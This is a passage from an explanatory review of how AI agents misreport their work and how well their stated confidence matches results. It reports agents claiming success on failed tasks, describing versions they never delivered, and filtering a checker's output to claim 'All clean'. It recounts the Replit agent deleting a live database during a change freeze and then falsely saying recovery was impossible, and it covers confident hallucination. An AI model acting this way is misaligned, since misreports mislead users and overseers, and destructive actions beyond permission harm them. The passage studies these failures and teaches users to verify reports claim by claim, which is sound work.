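Agents outside programming also report success falsely. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined simulated customer-service conversations with eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agent claimed success at the end of 45% of the failed airline conversations and 47% of the failed retail ones. For example, it might tell a customer that a refund was on its way when the database had no record of it. The figure was only 3% in telecom support, where the simulated customer could also operate the device and see whether it worked. This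 may have discouraged false claims, but one such domain isn't enough to rule out other explanations. All these percentages are shares of failures, so they can't be compared directly with the 37.24%.

### What happens after a user challenges a claim

Correcting a false report usually took more than one exchange. In the challenged cases that Yang and colleagues traced, it took a mean of 4.29 further user turns (median 3) and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.57). In the slowest tenth of cases, it took more than 32 minutes.

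The minutes cover only the time the agent spent responding and running tools. The total delay was longer because the user also spent time reading, testing or typing. The minutes include any work needed to finish the task. In the pull request case, the agent would have had to push to the fork even if it had reported the problem honestly, so the false report caused only part of the follow-up.

The users also expressed dissatisfaction more often, in 40.28% of 849 messages, compared with 17.90% of 849 messages from other SWE-chat sessions. Leaving out the message in which each user first challenged the claim reduced the share to 30.71%. GPT-5.6 Luna labeled the emotion in the users' messages, and the researchers reviewed the labels.

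This comparison does not show that the false reports caused the dissatisfaction. The cases were selected because a user had objected to something, so we would expect some extra dissatisfaction in them anyway. In many of them the software was also still broken, which annoys people even when the agent describes it honestly. Yang and colleagues did not match the two groups by task or check the comparison sessions for false reports, and several messages could come from the same unhappy user. An experiment could separate these causes by giving people the same faulty work with either an accurate or a false report.

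### Automatic checking

Checking every claim by hand is slow, so Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to do it. The model receives the report and the conversation and tool records that preceded it. It picks out the checkable claims, searches the records for evidence on each, and labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, with reasons. It uses the four categories as a guide to what to look for, such as a test result that belongs to an older version. It receives no records from after the report, so it works with the same information a user could have at that point.

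For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it caught (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| F1 for unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
| F1 for faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
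| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) with equal weight:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores. It understates the difference between the methods for someone who mainly wants to catch false claims, because both did well on the faithful claims, which were far more numerous. Converted into counts, the scores show that FaithDetector caught 421 of the 484 unfaithful claims and raised 42 false alarms, while the plain request caught 289 and raised 78 false alarms.

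One claim that only FaithDetector caught was that a list had "infinite scroll", which should load more items as the user moves down the page. The code instead loaded them when the user pressed a "Load more" button. In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged a claim that an installation command had generated a particular file, because the agent had never checked whether the file existed. The annotators accepted the claim because the file had not existed before, the command normally creates it, and the installation had succeeded.

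The method depends on a complete record. If the log omits a command's output, or the important event happened on a server the agent didn't inspect, the detector has nothing to compare the claim with. The evaluation left out claims that the annotators could not settle from the records, so the scores are little evidence of how the detector would handle them. Yang and colleagues also warn that the annotations and the detector may share some errors, and that the test doesn't show which part of the design produced the improvement.

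Models have performed poorly as checkers in other studies. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had Claude Haiku 4.5 decide whether logs supported agents' claims, then checked 99 of its decisions by hand. The model accepted 67% of those claims, while the human coder accepted 36%. In Advani's tests, judges such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 read whole customer-service conversations and decided whether the agent had completed the task. Given one false success and one real success, the best setup would have rated the false one as more suspicious about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Confident closing language made the judges more likely to believe the task was complete, whether or not it was.

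FaithDetector's better results may come from its newer model, from checking one claim at a time, or from the kind of records it had. The studies differ in too many ways to tell. Anyone who adopts such a checker should first try it on reports whose errors they already know, including some that confidently make false claims.

An agent trained on a detector's verdicts may learn to write claims that the detector misses, or to claim very little. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest scoring the report separately from the task and giving a low score to reports that hedge about work the records clearly support.

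### Agents that report on software they built

A developer may also ask an agent to build another agent, and then has to rely on two sets of reports. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 25 such tasks, which required them to create new agents, add features to existing ones or improve their scores. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, two versions of DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6.

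The researchers compared the coding agents' final reports with the records of their work. The records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on tasks to create an agent and 3 of 19 on tasks to improve one. All nine were among the 40 reports in which the agents claimed to have completed the task. In the other 21, the agents admitted partial completion or failure, and the records contradicted none of these. An admission of failure may therefore suggest that the rest of a report is accurate, though such reports also contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

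The overall rate, 9 in 61, is much lower than 37.24%, but Wang and colleagues used a stricter definition. They counted only reports that the records contradicted, whereas Yang and colleagues also counted claims that went beyond the evidence. A report on an agent's development could also be accurate even if the agent failed on new test cases. This happened often, since the newly created agents averaged only 11.2 out of 100 on those cases.

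Several of the false reports described a version other than the one delivered. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the final file differed from every version it had run. GPT-5.5 described improvements it had made to a file in a later round of work, but the version selected for delivery came from an earlier round, when the file was still identical to the one it had started with.

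The agents that the coding agents modified also made false claims. In 13 of the 33 cases where a coding agent delivered changes to an existing agent, the modified agent reported results that its own logs or files contradicted. One said it had applied a set of changes exactly once when it had not applied them at all.

### The Replit database deletion

An agent can also falsely report a failure, as happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from the programming service Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. It then falsely told him that he could not get the data back.

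| What the agent told Lemkin | What is known |
|---|---|
| It had deleted the live database without permission | True. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and called this unacceptable |
| It ran the command because it "panicked" when the database looked empty | Unverified. This is the agent's own explanation after the event |
| Rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible, and it had destroyed every version of the database | False. Lemkin recovered the data |

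The accounts differ on how Lemkin recovered the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes his post that "the rollback did work", Fortune describes a manual recovery, and heise online's *Artificial intelligence* mentions a backup that could be imported. In all three, the agent was wrong. Lemkin could have tested its claim by trying the rollback or reading about it, since the feature covered "any database changes", according to the description quoted by The Stack.

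Lemkin also complained that, before the deletion, the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and reports and had lied about a test. These complaints rest on his own posts. The Register asked Replit for comment but had received none by publication. Masad later announced several safeguards, including automatically separating development databases from live ones.

The agent's detailed, severe apology called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part", which may have made its next statement, about the rollback, more believable. Someone who believed that statement might have started rebuilding the database by hand or overwritten data that was still recoverable. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's account had he known what he has since learned.

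ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* describes a second case from the same month, in which Google's command-line agent lost a user's files while moving them to a new folder. According to the agent's later account, the command to create the folder had probably failed, and the agent had misread the move commands as successful. Checking that the folder existed before moving anything into it would have exposed the problem before any files were lost.

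### Checking a report claim by claim

A user can check a report by splitting it into separate claims and deciding what evidence each one needs before looking at what the assistant offers. Otherwise it is easy to accept 225 passing tests as evidence that something was delivered. Suppose the assistant that edited the services contract makes four claims in its report: "I corrected the spelling in clause 7 and made no other changes. All the cross-references are correct, and the final version is in the shared folder."

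| Claim | Evidence needed | What to confirm about the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It corrected clause 7 | A diff that shows the correction | The diff is of this contract and not of another draft |
| It made no other changes | A diff of the whole document, and a list of changed files | The comparison runs from the version before the assistant started to the version the user will sign |
| All the cross-references are correct | A list of every reference and the clause it points to | The list covers the schedules, and its clause numbers come from the final text |
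| The final version is in the shared folder | The file, opened from that folder | Its contents match the version in the diff |

The last column shows whether the evidence concerns the same object, version and conditions as the claim. The agent in the pull request case had evidence about the wrong object, because it had pushed to a different repository. The health check on the live service tested an older version. Conditions matter most for claims that something works. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent tested a software plugin outside the real application, using a simulated connection, then assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin hung as soon as the user tried it in the application.

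The evidence should come from the files, the log or a fresh check. The assistant's answer to "Are you sure?" is another claim to verify, as is a statement that it is 95% sure. Asking for a command's full output is more useful, because a summary can leave out the errors. One agent in the same study filtered a code checker's output down to a line showing 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent then reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error.

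The user can then mark each claim as supported, contradicted or unverified. An unverified claim may still be true, and the user can often replace it with a narrower one that the evidence supports. For the plugin, Yang and colleagues suggest reporting that the test with the simulated connection succeeded and that startup in the real application "remains to be checked". If another person or agent will continue the work, the unverified claims should go into the handover notes as unfinished checks, since whoever takes over may read only the notes.

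Few users have time to check every sentence this way. The claims that are always worth checking are those a user relies on to decide whether to sign, merge, deploy or delete something, and those saying that something can't be undone. In the contract, the first claim to check is "made no other changes", because the diff that tests it would also reveal the new liability cap in clause 12.

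## Measuring whether stated confidence matches results

An assistant's stated confidence could help users decide which claims in a report to check first, but only if it is related to how often the assistant is right. Testing this requires collecting many predictions and comparing each one with how the task turned out.

### Scoring predictions

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, reports 73% confidence of success on each, and succeeds on 35. Its overconfidence is the average stated confidence minus the success rate, or 38 percentage points.

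An average can hide errors that cancel out. If an agent says 90% on half its tasks and 10% on the other half, and succeeds on half of each group, its overconfidence is zero even though every prediction is 40 points off. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this. It sorts predictions into bands, such as 70% to 80%, and averages the size of the gap in each band:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |c_b − s_b|

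Here N is the total number of predictions, n_b the number in band b, c_b their average confidence and s_b their success rate. The first agent has an ECE of 0.38 and the second 0.40.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. For the agent that always says 73%, it is

0.35 × (1 − 0.73)² + 0.65 × (0 − 0.73)² ≈ 0.372

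An agent that always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, which is a useful baseline. If the agent said 35% every time, it would score about 0.228 and be perfectly calibrated, but the user would still not know which 35 of the 100 tasks had succeeded and would have to check them all.

Discrimination is the agent's ability to tell good work from bad. It is usually scored with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. An agent that gives the same estimate every time scores 0.5, even if it is well calibrated.

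The last agent in this table is more useful. Its stated confidence is 65% on 40 tasks, of which 26 succeed, and 15% on the other 60, of which 9 succeed.

| The agent says | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% on every task | 38 points | 0.38 | 0.372 | 0.50 |
| 35% on every task | 0 | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |
| 65% on 40 tasks, 15% on 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.168 | 0.76 |

By reviewing only the 60 doubtful tasks, the user would find 51 of the 65 failures.

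Poor calibration is easier to correct than poor discrimination. An agent that said 99% before every success and 98% before every failure would be badly overconfident, but anyone with a record of its past results could learn to treat 98% as a sign of failure. If an agent always says 73% and succeeds 35% of the time, the record can be used to correct the number to 35%, but not to tell which attempts will fail.

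### What agents predicted about their own code

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, applied these measures to 100 tasks randomly drawn from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of hard programming problems. The solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. This agent could read the project's files but could not run the code or its tests.

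It made one estimate before the work began, based on the task description and existing code, and another after seeing the finished patch. In a third condition, it was told to look for bugs in the patch before making an estimate.

| Model and success rate | Estimate made | Average estimate | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
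| | After | 73% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| | After looking for bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | 77% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| | After looking for bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| | After | 61% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| | After looking for bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

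Every Brier score in the table is above 0.25, so a user would have done better to ignore the agent and assume a 50% chance each time.

The agents were also overconfident more often than underconfident. Across all models and methods, they estimated at least a 70% chance of success for 62% of the tasks that failed, but less than a 30% chance for only 11% of the tasks that succeeded. Low estimates were therefore rare, and a high estimate was weak evidence that a task had succeeded.

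To test whether models favor their own work, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini judge their own and each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT's average confidence was 74% in its own patches and 51% in Gemini's, while Gemini's was 72% in its own and 91% in GPT's. Both were more confident in GPT's patches, which had passed more often in the main experiment. Both were also overconfident about either model's work, so favoritism can't explain the main result.

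#### Judging a finished patch

For all three models, the AUROC of their confidence estimates was slightly higher before the work began than in the ordinary review afterward, but none of the differences was statistically significant. For Claude, the 95% confidence intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. Even if seeing the patch made no difference, three independent results would all favor the earlier estimate one time in eight. The safer conclusion is that seeing the patch did not noticeably help the models judge it.

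Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a patch makes a reviewer focus on whether the code looks plausible instead of on what makes the task hard. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. An agent that saw only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software qutebrowser runs on, and the agent had no way to look it up. A reviewer that saw a patch wrote that the "logic seems sound" and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

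The patch needed a name even though the correct one was uncertain, and the reviewer seems to have assumed that the uncertainty was resolved because a name was there. Someone reading the services contract could make the same mistake with an invented address, since a street and a postcode make it look complete.

In the example, a plausible patch raised confidence, but the averages don't show that this was typical. GPT's average estimate rose by about three points after it saw the patch, while Claude's fell by three and Gemini's, which started near the maximum, fell by 22.

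#### Doubts during the work

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates of success when the agent had completed 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Confidence fell as the work went on in 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's. Claude's average dropped from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, which is below its real success rate. Confidence was back up to 61% among the reviewers who saw its finished patches.

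Confidence fell by about the same amount whether the task was going to succeed or fail, and the two averages stayed within five points of each other. Claude's estimates fell slightly more on the successes (46 points) than on the failures (38 points). Stopping the agent when its confidence dropped would therefore have thrown away good work along with bad. Confidence may have fallen because half-finished code looks half-finished whether or not it ends up working, though nobody tested this explanation.

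Calibration nevertheless improved. GPT's ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.19 because most tasks failed, so any general drop in confidence brought its estimates closer to the actual success rate. Its AUROC stayed around 0.53. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point, but it had only 22 successes to rank, and the size of its drop in confidence did not predict the outcome.

### Asking the reviewer to look for bugs

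An ordinary reviewer tended to list what was good about a patch and rarely tried to break it. Kaddour and colleagues changed the instructions to make the reviewer search for edge cases, gaps and ways the patch might fail.

One patch that failed was supposed to make a new book identifier appear in search results on Open Library, an online catalog. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further and noticed that a later function would leave the identifier out of the results, so it gave the patch a 25% chance.

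The share of all failed tasks to which the reviewer gave at least 70% confidence fell from 72% to 45%. That is a large improvement, but the reviewers were still overconfident by 20 to 40 points, and the method cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

The new instructions lowered the GPT reviewer's estimates by 11 points on patches that passed and 12 points on those that failed, so it was no better at telling them apart. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated confidence into a success rate, worked much better. Applied to the ordinary reviews, it gave an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding reviews. If Kaddour and colleagues fitted the curve to the same tasks they scored it on, 0.01 is a best case. Because Platt scaling keeps the estimates in the same order, GPT's AUROC would stay at 0.58. Most of the corrected estimates would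 be near 35%, so they would be of little help in choosing what to review, even though they were well calibrated.

The results for the other two models are more promising. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8. The larger drops on failures suggest that the reviewers were finding real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

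Recalibration also requires a record of past tasks and their outcomes, which most users don't have. They can still ask the assistant to look for bugs, and may find the list of faults more useful than the percentage. In the Open Library case, a developer could check the missing identifier in a minute without trusting the 25% figure.

Agreement between models does not reliably mean they are right. Before the work started, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When they reviewed the patches for bugs, they agreed on 44% of them and were right about 38% of those.

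### How far the coding results apply

GPT's 35% success rate on 100 tasks has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so its overconfidence of 38 points is too large to be explained by chance. The AUROC figures are much less certain. Newer models have replaced all three models tested, so the exact figures no longer describe what most people use. None of the newer models has a published result on the same test, so it is unknown whether they are still overconfident.

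An agent's setup may matter as much as its model. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on three Qwen3.5 models four scientific tasks, such as estimating a galaxy's redshift (how much its light has stretched on the way to Earth) from images. They varied the information, time limit, instructions and model size, and ran each of the 432 combinations five times per task. Giving the agents more information about the task improved their calibration as well as their results.

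In 42% of the combinations, some runs finished within the time limit and others didn't. Because single outcomes depend partly on luck, no predictor can rank them perfectly, and a low AUROC from one run per task is slightly weaker evidence against a predictor. Tests of an assistant's confidence should repeat each task. Wiedmann and colleagues found that a reliable comparison needed about five runs.

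They also found that telling an agent to verify its answer barely changed how much it verified, even when it was told not to submit an answer without convincing evidence. Giving it a dedicated verification tool changed its behavior substantially. These results don't necessarily conflict with the benefits of bug-finding, because the reviewers in that experiment were separate agents with no other job, while these agents had a task to finish before time ran out.

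### Confident errors in factual answers

A model that doesn't know a fact can decline to answer, and a good test treats this differently from a wrong answer. One such test is AA-Omniscience, which covers fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs it and reports three scores:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
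- The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions it did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part.
- The net score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100.

On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67). The 12-point difference means it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Since it didn't get 21% of the questions right, its hallucination rate is 12 out of 21, or roughly 57%, though rounding allows anything from 51% to 63%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had one of 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). All these results are for the models' maximum effort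 settings.

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one, and these three models did so more than half the time. Fable 5.2's rate was 57%, but most of the answers it gave were right. Of every 100 questions, it answered about 79 correctly and 12 incorrectly, so about 13% of its answers were wrong.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest hallucination rates on the board, at 4% each. The next lowest is 8%, from LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, which is a reminder that a low rate can come from declining many questions. Fable 5.2 has the top three net scores, at different settings, and the lowest of them is 64. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score therefore can't be higher than 64, which means its accuracy at medium effort is at most about 66%.

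Which kind of model is better depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a cautious model answers 60 questions correctly and gets 4% of the other 40 wrong, which is 1.6 questions (the 60 is invented). If a wrong answer does w times as much harm as a right answer does good, the cautious model is better than Fable 5.2 when

60 − 1.6w > 79 − 12w, or w > 1.8

For trivia, w may be below 1.8. For a liability cap, it is far above.

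#### Changes from one model to the next

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The rise to 67 is a large improvement because the current version is harder, leaving out questions that nearly every model could answer. Memorizing the public questions is unlikely to explain the rise, since models scored almost the same on the public and private questions (a correlation of 0.991).

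The hallucination rate hasn't fallen steadily, however. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose from 22.0% to 23.8%. Fable 5.1 therefore gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so its net score didn't change.

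Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, released the same month, had a rate of 51%, down from its predecessor's 92%, with no loss of accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% isn't directly comparable, because the questions changed in October.

Developers' own figures need particular care. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's stated hallucination rate had changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours, and the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate. Both versions are far below the 51% and 92% from Artificial Analysis, so the two organizations can't be measuring the same thing, and readers need to know what each rate is a percentage of to interpret it.

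### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), three of whom worked at OpenAI, offer the most influential explanation of hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the first stage of training produces errors and that later training and testing reward models for presenting those errors as answers.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. A pretrained model can't work out a person's birthday from their name, so it has to have learned the date. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

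Their proof compares writing with judging. Imagine using the model to sort statements into valid and invalid, by treating a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Half the statements in the test are valid and half are random errors. The rate at which the model generates errors then satisfies

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V| / |E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| the number of plausible errors and δ a measure of miscalibration that is usually small after pretraining. For each birthday there are 364 wrong dates, so |V| / |E| is tiny. If the model has no idea of the date, it sorts no better than chance, its sorting error rate is close to one half, and the bound approaches 1. It will nearly always write a wrong date. A related result says that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining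 should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A fully trained assistant doesn't have to hallucinate, because it can say "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues argue that assistants seldom say this because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance even when p is very small.

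Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. Model A declines the other 40. Model B guesses and gets a fifth of them right, which gives it 8 more right answers and 32 wrong ones. (These numbers are invented.)

| Scoring | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for right, 0 for wrong or declined | 60 | 68 |
| 1 for right, −1 for wrong, 0 for declined | 60 | 36 |

A company that picks the model with the higher score under the first rule will pick the one that bluffs. More generally, if a wrong answer costs k points, a guess is worthwhile only when

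p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k / (1 + k)

With k = 1, as in AA-Omniscience, the model should be more than 50% sure before it answers, and with k = 9, more than 90% sure. The earlier rule for making an extra edit without asking has the same form.

Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are scored. They don't think more hallucination tests will solve the problem, since a few such tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

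### Evidence for and against this account

The change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 looks much like the change from Model A to Model B, with more attempts, higher accuracy and more wrong answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tests the cause more directly by rewarding models during training for saying "I don't know." Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The account predicts this result, because if the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a for admitting ignorance, guessing has a higher expected reward only when the probability of being right, p, is greater than a.

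GPT-6 Astra fits the pattern less well, because a model that guesses less should lose some accuracy if guesses are sometimes right, and Astra lost none. It may have been able to answer more questions without guessing than its predecessor could, which would have made up for the correct guesses it lost. Gemini 4 is a bigger problem for the claim that the main benchmarks have to change first, because the gap between its 4% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% shows that a developer can choose to discourage guessing. The incentives may also have begun to change, now that a widely followed ranking subtracts points for wrong answers.

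Incentives also don't explain how a model decides whether to answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) traces this decision in ten open models, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, to a circuit, a group of internal components that work together. The two explanations are compatible because training could have shaped the circuit.

The birthday argument has a more serious gap for editing assistants. The correct liability cap of $250,000 is in the contract the model has just read, so missing knowledge can't explain why it wrote $25,000. Kalai and colleagues do cover errors that contradict the user's text. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, though the word has only one. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to the model being poor at the task, which is true but does little to help predict them. Users therefore can't learn from a factual test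 how often an assistant will miscopy a figure.

The reward for guessing also doesn't explain why agents state 73% confidence when they succeed 35% of the time. A test that checks only the answer gives a model the same score whether it admits the answer is a guess or sounds certain. This removes the incentive to report confidence honestly, but it doesn't reward overstating it.

Preference training might provide that push. People, or a model trained on their judgments, compare pairs of answers, and training makes the assistant more likely to produce the kind they prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct, and that favoring length and confidence over accuracy will move a model toward detailed fabrications. The argument is plausible, but it does not show how much of current models' overconfidence comes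 from preference training. Preference training can also make models more accurate, and Kalai and colleagues cite work in which it reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

Both effects could occur together, depending on what the people comparing answers can check. They can recognize a familiar myth and give the answer that repeats it a lower rating. But someone choosing between "I made no other changes" and "I think that was the only change" would need a diff to know which report was accurate. Without a diff, they may well choose the report that sounds more certain.

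## How confident errors change users' trust

How a confident error affects a user's trust depends largely on whether the user finds out about it. Users who do usually rely on the assistant less afterward, though often still too much, while those who never find out may go on relying on it as before. Most of the evidence comes from question-answering experiments, so applying it to edits requires some inference.

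### Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and reliance by observing what people do with the AI's advice. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which each participant saw eight AI answers, four of them wrong. Participants rated the statement "I trust the AI system's outputs" on a seven-point scale and judged whether each answer was correct.

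Another method has people answer a question alone, shows them the AI's answer, and lets them change their own. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025) used this method with 283 people, who predicted whether university students would drop out based on their grades, family background and debts. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. The ideal rates would be 100% and 0%, so they had only a limited ability to tell good advice from bad.

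In a study by Spillner and colleagues, participants were right in 65.5% of cases on their own and 72.3% after seeing the AI's suggestions. The AI was right in about 73%, so they would have done just as well by copying it every time. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the participants who saw that explanation missed the instruction. That figure probably exaggerates their carelessness, because the case was the easiest in the set and the AI had agreed with everyone's first answer, so they had little reason to read on. A user has similarly little reason to read on when an assistant reports that it fixed a typo.

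Switching is hard to measure with edits because the user often has no first answer to switch from. Researchers could instead plant wrong changes in a document and count how many the user leaves in place.

### Trust with and without feedback

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on how an adviser's record affects people's reliance on it. They preregistered all four, which means that they published their hypotheses and planned analyses before analyzing any data. The basic procedure was the same each time:

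1. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and stated their confidence in each answer. One question was which would be smoother, a billiard ball or a model of the Earth reduced to the same size. In the first two experiments, they got about half the questions right.
2. They discussed four of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and then answered again. Depending on the group, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.
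3. They discussed a fifth question, on which the adviser always disagreed with them, and the researchers recorded whether they switched to its answer.

Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others didn't. The table shows how many switched on the fifth question. The last three columns refer to the adviser's record on the first four.

| Experiment | Adviser | Saw correct answers | Always right | Half right | Always wrong |
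|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 people) | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| 3 (97 people) | GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | | 48% |
| 4 (140 people) | GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | |
| 4 (123 people) | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | |

In the first two experiments, participants were very unsure about the fifth question, and the adviser's answer was correct about half the time. People who saw the correct answers relied less on an adviser that had been wrong, but without that feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no difference. Jones and colleagues estimate that people this unsure would have switched about 40% of the time by chance, which makes the 61% less striking.

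In Experiment 3, the fifth question was one the participant had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67% of participants gave up their correct answer if the adviser had always been right before, and 21% did if the adviser had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. That difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment provides no evidence that, without feedback, a bad record made the adviser either more or less persuasive.

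Experiment 3 had 420 participants. Those not in the table received a one-line hint ("The correct answer is ...") instead of a conversation. Of these, 17% switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation, so the adviser's arguments mattered as well as its record.

#### When a good record misleads

The 67% is an example of overreliance, since these people accepted a wrong answer, but they had good reasons to. Participants' confident answers were often wrong. Among answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were incorrect. Suppose an adviser that has been right four times out of four is right five times in six, and that its errors are independent of the participant's. When the two disagree, the chance that the participant's confident answer is the right one is

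(0.55 × 1/6) / (0.55 × 1/6 + 0.45 × 5/6) ≈ 20%

Switching was therefore reasonable, and it failed because the researchers had chosen questions on which it would. Users face the same difficulty with an editing assistant that has a good record. The record is a fair reason to trust the next edit, but it doesn't show whether that edit is wrong, and it makes the user less likely to check.

#### Whether trust starts high

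Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and lose it rather than gain it. In Experiment 4, GPT-5 changed people's minds in 83% of the conversations where it first disagreed with them, before it had a track record. The figure was 90% after four right answers, which was not a significant increase, and 55% after a mixed track record.

Experiment 3 fits this conclusion less well. Participants relied on the adviser that was always right much more with feedback (67%) than without it (38%), which suggests that people can gain trust in an adviser when they start out sure of their own answer. The feedback also showed them that two of their four confident answers were wrong, so some of the increase may reflect lower trust in themselves.

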